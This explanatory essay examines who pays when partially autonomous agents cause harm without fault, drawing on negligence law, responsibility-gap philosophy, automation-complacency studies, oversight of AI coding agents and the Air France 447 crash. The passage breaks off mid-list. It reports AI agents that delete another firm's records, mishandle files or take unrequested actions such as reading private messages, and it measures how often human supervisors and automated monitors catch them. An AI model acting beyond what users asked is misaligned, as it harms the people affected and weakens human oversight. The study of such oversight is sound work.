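# When Nobody Is at Fault: Harm by Partially Autonomous Agents and Who Should Pay

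## What it means for a failure to be nobody's fault

A partially autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions while a person has the job of watching it and stepping in. Examples include an airliner on autopilot, a car with driver assistance, a delivery robot with a remote minder, and a program that works through a company's files under an employee's eye. Such agents sometimes injure people or destroy things of value. Courts in most legal systems then look for someone who was careless and order that party to pay. In some cases they may find no one, because the person watching had no realistic chance to prevent the harm and everyone else took reasonable care. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this ever happens, and about who should bear the cost if it does.

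The five parties that matter are the agent; the supervisor, who watches it and may intervene; the deployer, who puts it to work and sets the supervisor's task; the developer, who builds it or trains its model; and the victim, who may have no connection to the others. Real supply chains are longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, adds data suppliers, firms that adapt a general model to a special task, and firms that write the software around the model. One company can fill several of these roles. The agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and any compensation has to come from the other people and companies involved.

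### An invented collision

Suppose a delivery company (the deployer) runs small wheeled robots on city streets, and another firm (the developer) built them. A supervisor in a control room watches the video feed and can take over the steering. A robot swerves into a cyclist 1.5 seconds after the first visible sign of trouble. The supervisor needs about 5 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and take control, so the collision happens about 3.5 seconds before the supervisor could have intervened. The injury costs $200,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The developer had tested the robot as thoroughly as a competent maker would, the deployer had followed the developer's instructions, the supervisor was watching the screen, and the cyclist was riding properly.

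In a variant of this case, also invented, no person or machine is physically harmed. A software agent tidying a booking system shared by several firms deletes the order records of a business that has no contract with the agent's deployer. The employee supervising the agent sees the deletion start but cannot stop it in time. The business loses its data and the sales that depended on them, again a $200,000 loss.

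### What the cyclist would have to prove

The cyclist's ordinary claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. A summary from Louisiana State University, the LSU Law Center's *Negligence*, gives the four things an American claimant must show:

- **Duty:** the defendant stood in a relationship to the claimant that required care.
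- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the care required.
- **Causation:** the breach produced the injury.
- **Damage:** the injury amounts to a loss that money can measure.

English lawyers divide the claim slightly differently. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists duty, breach, causation and a requirement that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. The claimant bears the burden of proof, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, and must show that the case is more than 50 percent likely to be true, according to an explainer in Lawfare.

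The standard of care is objective. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same circumstances, so a clumsy defendant can lose despite trying hard, and a careful one can win even when the harm is severe. The court compares professionals with a reasonable body of their own profession, so the standard changes as professional practice changes.

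The cyclist can prove most of the items on this list with little trouble. A company that sends machines into traffic very probably owes cyclists a duty of care, the robot plainly hit this one, and the bill is $200,000. But there was no breach, so there is no careless act whose consequences a court could trace.

The Law Commission gives a similar example. A household robot, rigorously tested and expressly designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them, injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can tell whether it mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner with the child out of the way. English law treats even a very small risk as foreseeable and does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism, which weakens any argument that no one could have foreseen the injury. A robot that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby somehow.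 But even if the injury was foreseeable, defendants who took all reasonable precautions are not in breach and owe nothing.

The loss then stays with the person who suffered it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm from AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its default position that, without fault and outside a narrow band of product claims, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The cyclist would therefore have to rely on savings, private insurance, or the state.

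One objection to the invented case is that it may have been unreasonable to put the robot on the street at all, with a supervisor who needs 5 seconds when collisions take 1.5. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, said in remarks reported by the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI, and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm. If the decision was careless, the deployer is at fault, and the case is no longer a failure without fault. But if the robots injure far fewer people per delivery than the vans they replaced, a reasonable company could deploy them while knowing that one will someday hit a cyclist. The harm that still occurs when everyone has taken reasonable care is the residual loss, and a failure without fault is one instance of it. Calling a failure nobody's fault is therefore a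 claim about the whole arrangement, including the choice to rely on a human supervisor, and not just about the last second and a half.

### Ways to be liable without being careless

Under strict liability, a court can order a defendant to pay for harm it caused even if it was not negligent. The claimant must still prove causation, and the rule applies only to kinds of activity or harm that a legislature or court has already made subject to strict liability.

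Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another person, typically an employee, committed. It applies only when that person is liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it can therefore cover an employee's careless use of an AI agent but not the agent's own acts.

Strict product liability makes a producer pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the producer was careful. The victim must still prove a defect, and a well-made robot that hits someone may not have one.

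English law has one further exception that matters for deployers. Some duties are "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe, and the party that owes one is responsible for the result whoever or whatever did the work. A&O Shearman reports that, on the taskforce's analysis, a National Health Service trust could be liable when a diagnostic tool it bought harms a patient, even if the trust took every reasonable step. This exception doesn't help the cyclist, who is nobody's patient or employee.

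The business that lost its records is in a worse position than the cyclist. It suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage, and courts often refuse to compensate that in negligence even when somebody was careless. The English product liability statute generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, and it covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not a deleted order book.

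### No fault, or no proof of fault

A victim may recover nothing because nobody was careless, or because somebody was and the victim can't prove it. When answering questions about "liability gaps", Lavy distinguished between cases where an entirely reasonable deployment leads to harm and cases where a claimant can't prove what caused the harm.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. In 30 of 100 collisions like the cyclist's, the robot swerved because a technician had botched a software update. In the other 70, nobody did anything wrong. If the robots' logs do not show which collisions are which, each cyclist can establish only a 30 percent chance that carelessness was the cause, so all 100 lose. Carelessness caused $6 million of the $20 million in total losses, and better logs would let the 30 cyclists harmed by it recover that amount. The other 70 would still have no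 claim for their $14 million in losses.

The proof problem is likely to grow as agents delegate to other agents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a person who gives a task to one agent, which spreads the work over thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything. Courts can ease the problem by drawing inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and in asbestos cases English judges relaxed the ordinary test of causation because scientists could not tell whose fibres had caused the disease. Lavy, pointing to those cases, considers the proof gap more theoretical than real. That may be right, although no English court appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet. These methods only work when someone has breached a duty, so they cannot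 help a victim of a failure without fault.

### Payment, prevention and blame

People who worry about a "gap" after an accident of this kind may mean any of three things. In a payment gap, nobody compensates the victim. In a prevention gap, nobody has a reason to stop the next accident. In a blame gap, nobody deserves resentment or punishment for what happened. These are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

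New Zealand runs a no-fault accident scheme, which the law firm Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* suggests as a possible model for AI. A fund like that would close the payment gap, because it would pay the cyclist whether or not anyone was careless. But if every robot company paid the same flat levy into it, the prevention gap would remain, because no company would save money by making its robots swerve less. A fine paid to the state would give the developer a reason to improve the robot but wouldn't compensate the cyclist. Negligence law leaves both gaps open in the invented case. Once the developer has met the standard of reasonable care, it doesn't have to pay for the next $200,000 injury, and any pressure to do better has to come from customers, regulators or conscience.

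People tend to blame someone even when nobody is at fault. The deployer could dismiss the supervisor for being the person who was watching. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human in that position, who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Even if the supervisor's attention had drifted, as often happens when a machine almost never errs (automation complacency), paying attention would not have let them do 5 seconds' work in 1.5. Dismissing them would neither pay for the cyclist's treatment nor change the robot.

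### Matthias's responsibility gap and a reply

The best-known philosophical version of the problem comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a real choice between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control because it describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the consequences. If it doesn't, as when a candle explodes instead of burning, the manufacturer is responsible.

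Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Operators can no longer rely on the manual to know what to expect, and the manufacturer cannot predict what the machine will learn from its surroundings. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Matthias concludes that nobody in such cases has enough control to bear responsibility, and that holding someone responsible would be unjust. On his account, human supervision is also impossible when the machine has better information than the person or works too fast, like the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

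Matthias acknowledges that accidents with nobody responsible are older than learning machines. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society blames no one and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias's new claim is that the class of such cases is growing. The claim is persuasive about blame but much less persuasive about payment, and Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. For instance, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run near their best does not rule out an error. That seems right for blaming a particular engineer, but an insurer can set a premium from the statistics alone.

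Lawyers have since disagreed about how far to follow this reasoning. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars treat AI as uniquely disruptive and doubt that developers or deployers should be liable in tort. The taskforce takes nearly the opposite view. As Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises it, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely the developer is to be liable. In its statement, the taskforce considers the developer or deployer highly likely to be liable unless the system's acts were of an unforeseeable kind. That is hard to reconcile with its own default rule that a loss without fault stays with whoever suffered it. The taskforce also concedes that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law.

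In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener denies that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that accidents with AI leave too many responsible people rather than too few. He understands responsibility as answerability, the position of someone who can properly be asked to account for their conduct. He argues that causing a harm is enough to make someone answerable for it if they had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology, and he would wrong them a second time if he shrugged off the accident as nothing to do with him. If the lorry were self-driving, many people would be candidates for answerability under the same condition, including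 the software engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning screens and the user.

Other philosophers reject the premise. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the faultless driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. Kiener admits that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. Even if it succeeds, it fills the blame gap with something milder than blame, namely the cyclist's right to hear from the developer, the deployer and the supervisor what happened and what care they took. On Kiener's account, each of them can still avoid paying compensation by showing that they took sufficient care, which leaves the cyclist to bear the $200,000 loss.

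## Why people stop noticing errors in a machine that usually works

The supervisor in the invented collision was watching the screen, but this did not prevent the crash. In many other accidents, the supervisor has time to act but does not notice the error. Whether that is careless depends partly on whether almost anyone in the same position would have missed it too. Psychologists have studied missed errors of this kind since the 1940s.

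### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search a screen for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test using a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped forward one step each second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. A fresh observer sees a double jump easily, but in the results Mackworth published in 1948, people missed about 16 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

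Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they still argue about its cause. Some think attention wanders because so little happens. Others think watching closely for rare events is hard work and people run out of capacity for it, which fits how people who do such tasks describe them, as tiring and stressful. The cause affects the remedy, because an extra task might rouse a bored supervisor but would make things worse for an exhausted one.

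### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Most supervisors do other work while they watch a machine, such as answering messages or running several agents at once, and they seldom have to intervene. As a result, they check the machine less, which is called automation complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a moving target by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated system that monitored the aircraft's gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this design in detail for a run with 24 adults. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every 10-minute block. The automation corrected most of them, and participants had 10 seconds to spot each of the others and press a key. For half the participants,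 the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 faults corrected per block. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every block.

People whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82 percent of the faults it missed, compared with about 33 percent for people whose automation had constant reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. In the 24-person run, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up with the other group.

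How good the constant automation was made no significant difference. People did about as badly with a system that caught only 9 of 16 faults as with one that caught 14. The researchers' explanation, taken from the psychologist Ellen Langer, is that people decide early on what a device is like and stop revising that judgement if the device never changes. They suggest that the problem could persist with automation that is more than 99 percent reliable, but they did not test any that reliable.

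When participants only had to monitor the gauges, they detected faults very efficiently under both kinds of automation. They could see the faults, then, but missed them when the manual tasks competed for their attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, around this point. They argue that a person with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine handles to the ones it doesn't. Because the machine rarely fails, the shift rarely causes harm, so nothing prompts the person to reverse it. Some people even look straight at the relevant display and fail to take it in.

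Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or wait for its alarm instead of examining the evidence. This bias affected teams as well as individuals. A company that responds to a missed error by telling its staff to pay more attention is therefore unlikely to prevent further misses.

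### Losing the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) adds that supervision gets harder because automation takes away practice. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People who seldom do the job by hand get worse at it and lose some of the knowledge they need to work out what has gone wrong. But they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the process by operating it manually, but their successors would not have. The systems that need human intervention least often may therefore need the most spending on training.

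A recent experiment with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software, gives this argument some support. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports how 36 people supervised an agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The rates are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. The useful skill was the ability to do the work oneself, which delegation erodes. One person the researchers interviewed before the experiment described their coding skills as "getting rusty".

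### What happens when errors are rare

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions each working day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. Over a year of 250 working days, it takes 50,000 actions, 25 of them harmful. A supervisor who detects 80 percent of the harmful actions stops 20 and misses 5. One who detects 33 percent, the rate for constant automation in the flight simulation, stops about 8 and misses about 17.

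Now suppose the developer makes the agent four times as reliable, so that only one action in 8,000 is harmful. The yearly average falls to 6.25 harmful actions. But if the supervisor relaxes as a result and the detection rate drops from 80 to 20 percent, 5 of them still get through, the same number as before. These detection rates are invented, and a real supervisor's might fall by less. Still, a detection rate measured when errors are common may not hold when they are rare.

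Researchers can't keep people in a laboratory for 2,000 actions to see how they respond to a single faulty one, so most experiments make errors more frequent. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, put a hidden defect in one task out of three. Studies like this probably overstate how many errors people would catch when supervising a mature agent, which makes fewer of them.

### Supervising AI agents

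Undetected errors are common in reported incidents with AI agents. In 152 of the 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

The usual safeguard is a permission request. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. The approval rate alone is little evidence of whether users are checking, because if one request in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.95 percent of them. To find out, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many the users refuse.

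In an Anthropic test reported by the software blog Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't explain why people who had only just started missed about five commands in six. At the overall rate of 13.6 percent, people reviewing the agent with 25 harmful actions a year would miss between 21 and 22 of them. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated review the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

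Part of the problem may lie in the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive supervisor may not be able to tell from the request.

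Clearer requests do not solve the problem either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The interface described every action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on actions one at a time approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones, though the session was too short to cause much fatigue. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88 percent of the participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But 35 percent let it read private messages.

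The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had a clearer standard, because the code either met the requirements or didn't. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these covered only basic functionality. They still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. A supervisor's honest belief that they checked properly is therefore weak evidence that they did.

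People may also check one part of an agent's work carefully and approve another with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss an action such as deleting a file, which may leave no trace in the code. Respondents who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. That fits the older finding that warnings do little, but heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

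### When checking less is the sensible choice

In the 2000 paper *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so the best strategy is to check a reliable machine rarely. Someone who follows that strategy perfectly will still miss some faults. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

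Suppose each check takes a minute of a supervisor's time, costs $0.60, and always reveals a harmful action. If one action in 2,000 is harmful and the average loss is $1,000, a check saves $0.50 on average. Checking every action would then cost more than it saves, and a sensible policy would miss some errors. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found some of this reasoning among the software practitioners they interviewed and surveyed, who adjusted their scrutiny to the consequences of an action, their trust in the agent and the time available. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in usage data. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have learned where to look. Salerno and colleagues caution, though, that repeated approvals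 may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference.

The objection also partly applies to the flight simulation. The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also to watch for failures. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. But the group with varying automation received the same instructions and faced the same number of faults on average, and it caught far more of them with no worse tracking. The constant group could thus have checked the gauges more and lost little by it, so it is hard to believe that its level of checking was optimal.

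The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. In the software example from the previous section, an agent deleted another firm's order records and caused a $200,000 loss. If one action in 2,000 does that, a check that reliably reveals it is worth $100. A deployer who will never have to compensate the other firm can leave that loss out, and rare checking will then look optimal to the deployer even though it is very bad for the victim. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin applies the Learned Hand formula, which treats a party as negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Moray and Inagaki's argument can excuse a supervisor under that test only if the calculation includes outsiders' potential losses.

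Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" is a label people attach to an accident afterwards, and that it explains nothing because no observation could prove it wrong. For example, the coding manual for NASA's aviation incident database, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote in their 1992 report, defines complacency partly by "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator often knows the assumption was unjustified only because something went wrong. A pilot who checked the instruments just as often on an uneventful flight would seem efficient.

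Htin writes that the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021, failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned because the system's reliability had lulled them. An investigator may be able to establish what the pilots failed to do, but the claim that they were lulled is an inference about their state of mind.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much weaker against the experiments, because the researchers set the conditions in advance and compared how many faults each group caught, so the result could have gone the other way. The arrangement that the constant group worked under lowered their detection rate, and the comparison gives no reason to think they were lazier people. If most competent people would miss an error under an arrangement, a supervisor who missed it may well have taken reasonable care, and it is more useful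 to ask why the deployer chose that arrangement. Htin would treat deployers as negligent if they put a person in charge of an AI system without designing the job around the limits of human attention.

### What has improved detection

Varying the automation's reliability produced the largest gain in the flight simulation, but nobody would make a real autopilot less reliable for half the flight to keep the pilot alert. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a more practical method. They returned the monitoring task to manual control for 10 minutes in the middle of a session, and participants detected more failures after the automation resumed.

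Seeing the machine fail also helps people notice errors, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Detection also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results, but practice may explain some of the rise. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience wrong diagnoses from an automated aid and only warned others that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, although some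 of them still followed a wrong one.

Supervisors can also make decisions before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring is the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well over time, and that people should put more effort into setting the agent's limits in advance. Yan tested a simple form of this by letting one group write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided every case separately. This was because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that were referred to them. The few "never" rules worked every time, stopping 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice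 them.

Automated screening has a similar weakness if it leaves the decision to a person. For a third group in Yan's study, a model reviewed each action first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46 percent of them.

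## Mode confusion and the three judgments on Air France Flight 447

Supervisors can also watch a machine closely and still be wrong about what it is doing, often because it has several modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds, so the same action can have different effects in different modes, as typing does with caps lock on or off. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a riskier example from an airliner, where pilots used the same display to enter either a rate of descent in feet per minute or an angle of descent in degrees. Entries for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, and the active mode determined which one the aircraft flew.

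Mode confusion is a supervisor's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or will do next. A simple word processor changes mode only when the user changes it, but an autopilot also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or nears an unsafe speed. Pilots can therefore become confused without touching anything, and their mistake may be failing to step in.

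Sarter and Woods attribute a 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore partly to a mode that the pilot selected without realising it. The pilot entered a lower target altitude, probably not expecting this to change the mode. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, the autopilot switched to a mode in which the aircraft descends with its engines idling and preset altitude limits do not apply. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

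### How well pilots understood their autopilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more informative than the percentages. Twenty-eight reports were about mode changes that nobody had commanded. In another incident, a crew waited for the autopilot to begin its descent, but it didn't because they had left the original cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control told them to fly lower. The plane had slowed from 280 to 190 knots by the time they started down.

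The researchers then tested 20 pilots, one at a time, on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that lasted about an hour. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training for it. The flight included tasks chosen to expose misunderstandings, and the researchers asked about other events they had no time to simulate. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

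The pilots did much worse when something unusual happened. Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle. At that speed it is still pushing the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot only pulls the levers back, they will move forward again. One of the four who gave the right answer didn't know why the step mattered. Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the guidance had disappeared.

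A pilot's answer to a question is only a rough guide to what he or she would do on a runway. Some of the 16 pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, which might have worked. But the pilots seem to have been unaware of how much they didn't know. One said in the debriefing, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, found that mode errors persisted in a full simulation of the more heavily automated Airbus A320, and that there seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. Between 19 and 86 percent gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the event. An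 investigator can therefore infer little from a pilot's general competence about whether that pilot would have understood a particular surprise.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without an immediate instruction and gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and its users don't fully understand it. They objected to classifying the resulting accidents as either human error or too much automation, and preferred to call them breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. That may be the best description for an engineer, but a court can fine only a person or an organization, so it has to decide whose conduct produced the breakdown.

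### The last minutes of Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing all 228. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered from the sea bed in May 2011. The times here come from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

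The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had computers that interpreted the pilot's stick movements according to a set of rules called a flight-control law, which is a kind of mode. Under normal law, the computers stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. If they lose reliable data, alternate law takes over and this protection is gone. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the aircraft falls even with the engines at full power. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

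The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02, leaving two copilots in charge. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flight hours, and the pilot monitoring, in the left-hand seat, had 6,547.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed sensors. The controls change to alternate law. The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose, and the stall warning sounds briefly twice. |
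| 2:10:16 | The pilot monitoring announces that they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
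| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speeds become invalid again, and the stall warning stops after 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning sounds again. |
| 2:14:17 | Automatic warnings of the approaching surface begin. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings stop as the aircraft hits the sea, with its nose still 16 degrees up. |

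### What the crew could have known

In the first half minute, the pilots knew that their speed readings had failed, and one said so within 11 seconds. They could not tell their true speed from the displays or know how soon the readings would return, but they could tell that they were climbing. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb, compared the instruments, and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. So the information they needed to avoid the stall was available, and one of them had partly worked out what to do.

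The stall warning is harder to assess. It was loud, it included a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. A different alarm had already sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of this warning. The BEA thought that noise and the workload might have kept the crew from identifying the stall warning at all.

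The pilots may instead have heard the stall warning and not believed it. It had already sounded briefly and stopped, and crews in earlier incidents had often doubted such warnings. Many pilots also believed that this kind of aircraft could not stall, which is roughly true under normal law but false under alternate law. The pilot monitoring had announced the change of law, but the BEA thought the pilot flying might not have understood what it implied. The pilot flying also seems to have feared flying too fast. About 51 seconds after the continuous warning began, this pilot mentioned an impression that "we have speed" and then cut the thrust.

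The clearest sign of mode confusion involves the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot how to steer towards the current target. During the cruise, the target was a steady altitude. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came and went, and returned four seconds before the continuous stall warning began. By then their mode had changed, and the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Nobody in the cockpit announced the new mode. The BEA suggested that the pilot flying may have followed the bars' guidance to climb, believing that it led back to the cruising altitude. The procedure for unreliable speed readings recommended switching the bars off for this sort of reason, but the crew did not do this.

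This explanation depends on an inference about the pilot's beliefs. The recorders show that the pilot's stick movements roughly matched what the bars indicated, but not why they matched. The previous section described a similar difficulty with claims that a crew had become complacent.

The crew's evidence became worse after the captain returned. The computers had rejected the speed readings because the nose was so far above the direction of travel, and without valid speeds the stall warning stopped. When the pilot flying finally, and correctly, lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot relying on the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem. The captain had not seen the climb, and when he returned the aircraft was close to the altitude where he had left it. He would have had to ask the copilots what had happened,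 and the BEA judged that the situation was too urgent for him to do so.

The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the disconnection to the impact, but only part of that time was useful. The BEA concluded that by about 2:12, a little under two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. That is far longer than the 1.5 seconds in the invented robot collision. The physical action required was simple, but the crew would have needed most of that time to work out which of several contradictory signals to believe.

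### The investigators' account

The BEA summarised the accident as a succession of six events. The first was the temporary inconsistency between the speed readings, with the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law that followed. The other five were things that the crew did or failed to do:

- The pilot flying made control inputs that destabilised the flight path.
- The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the appropriate procedure.
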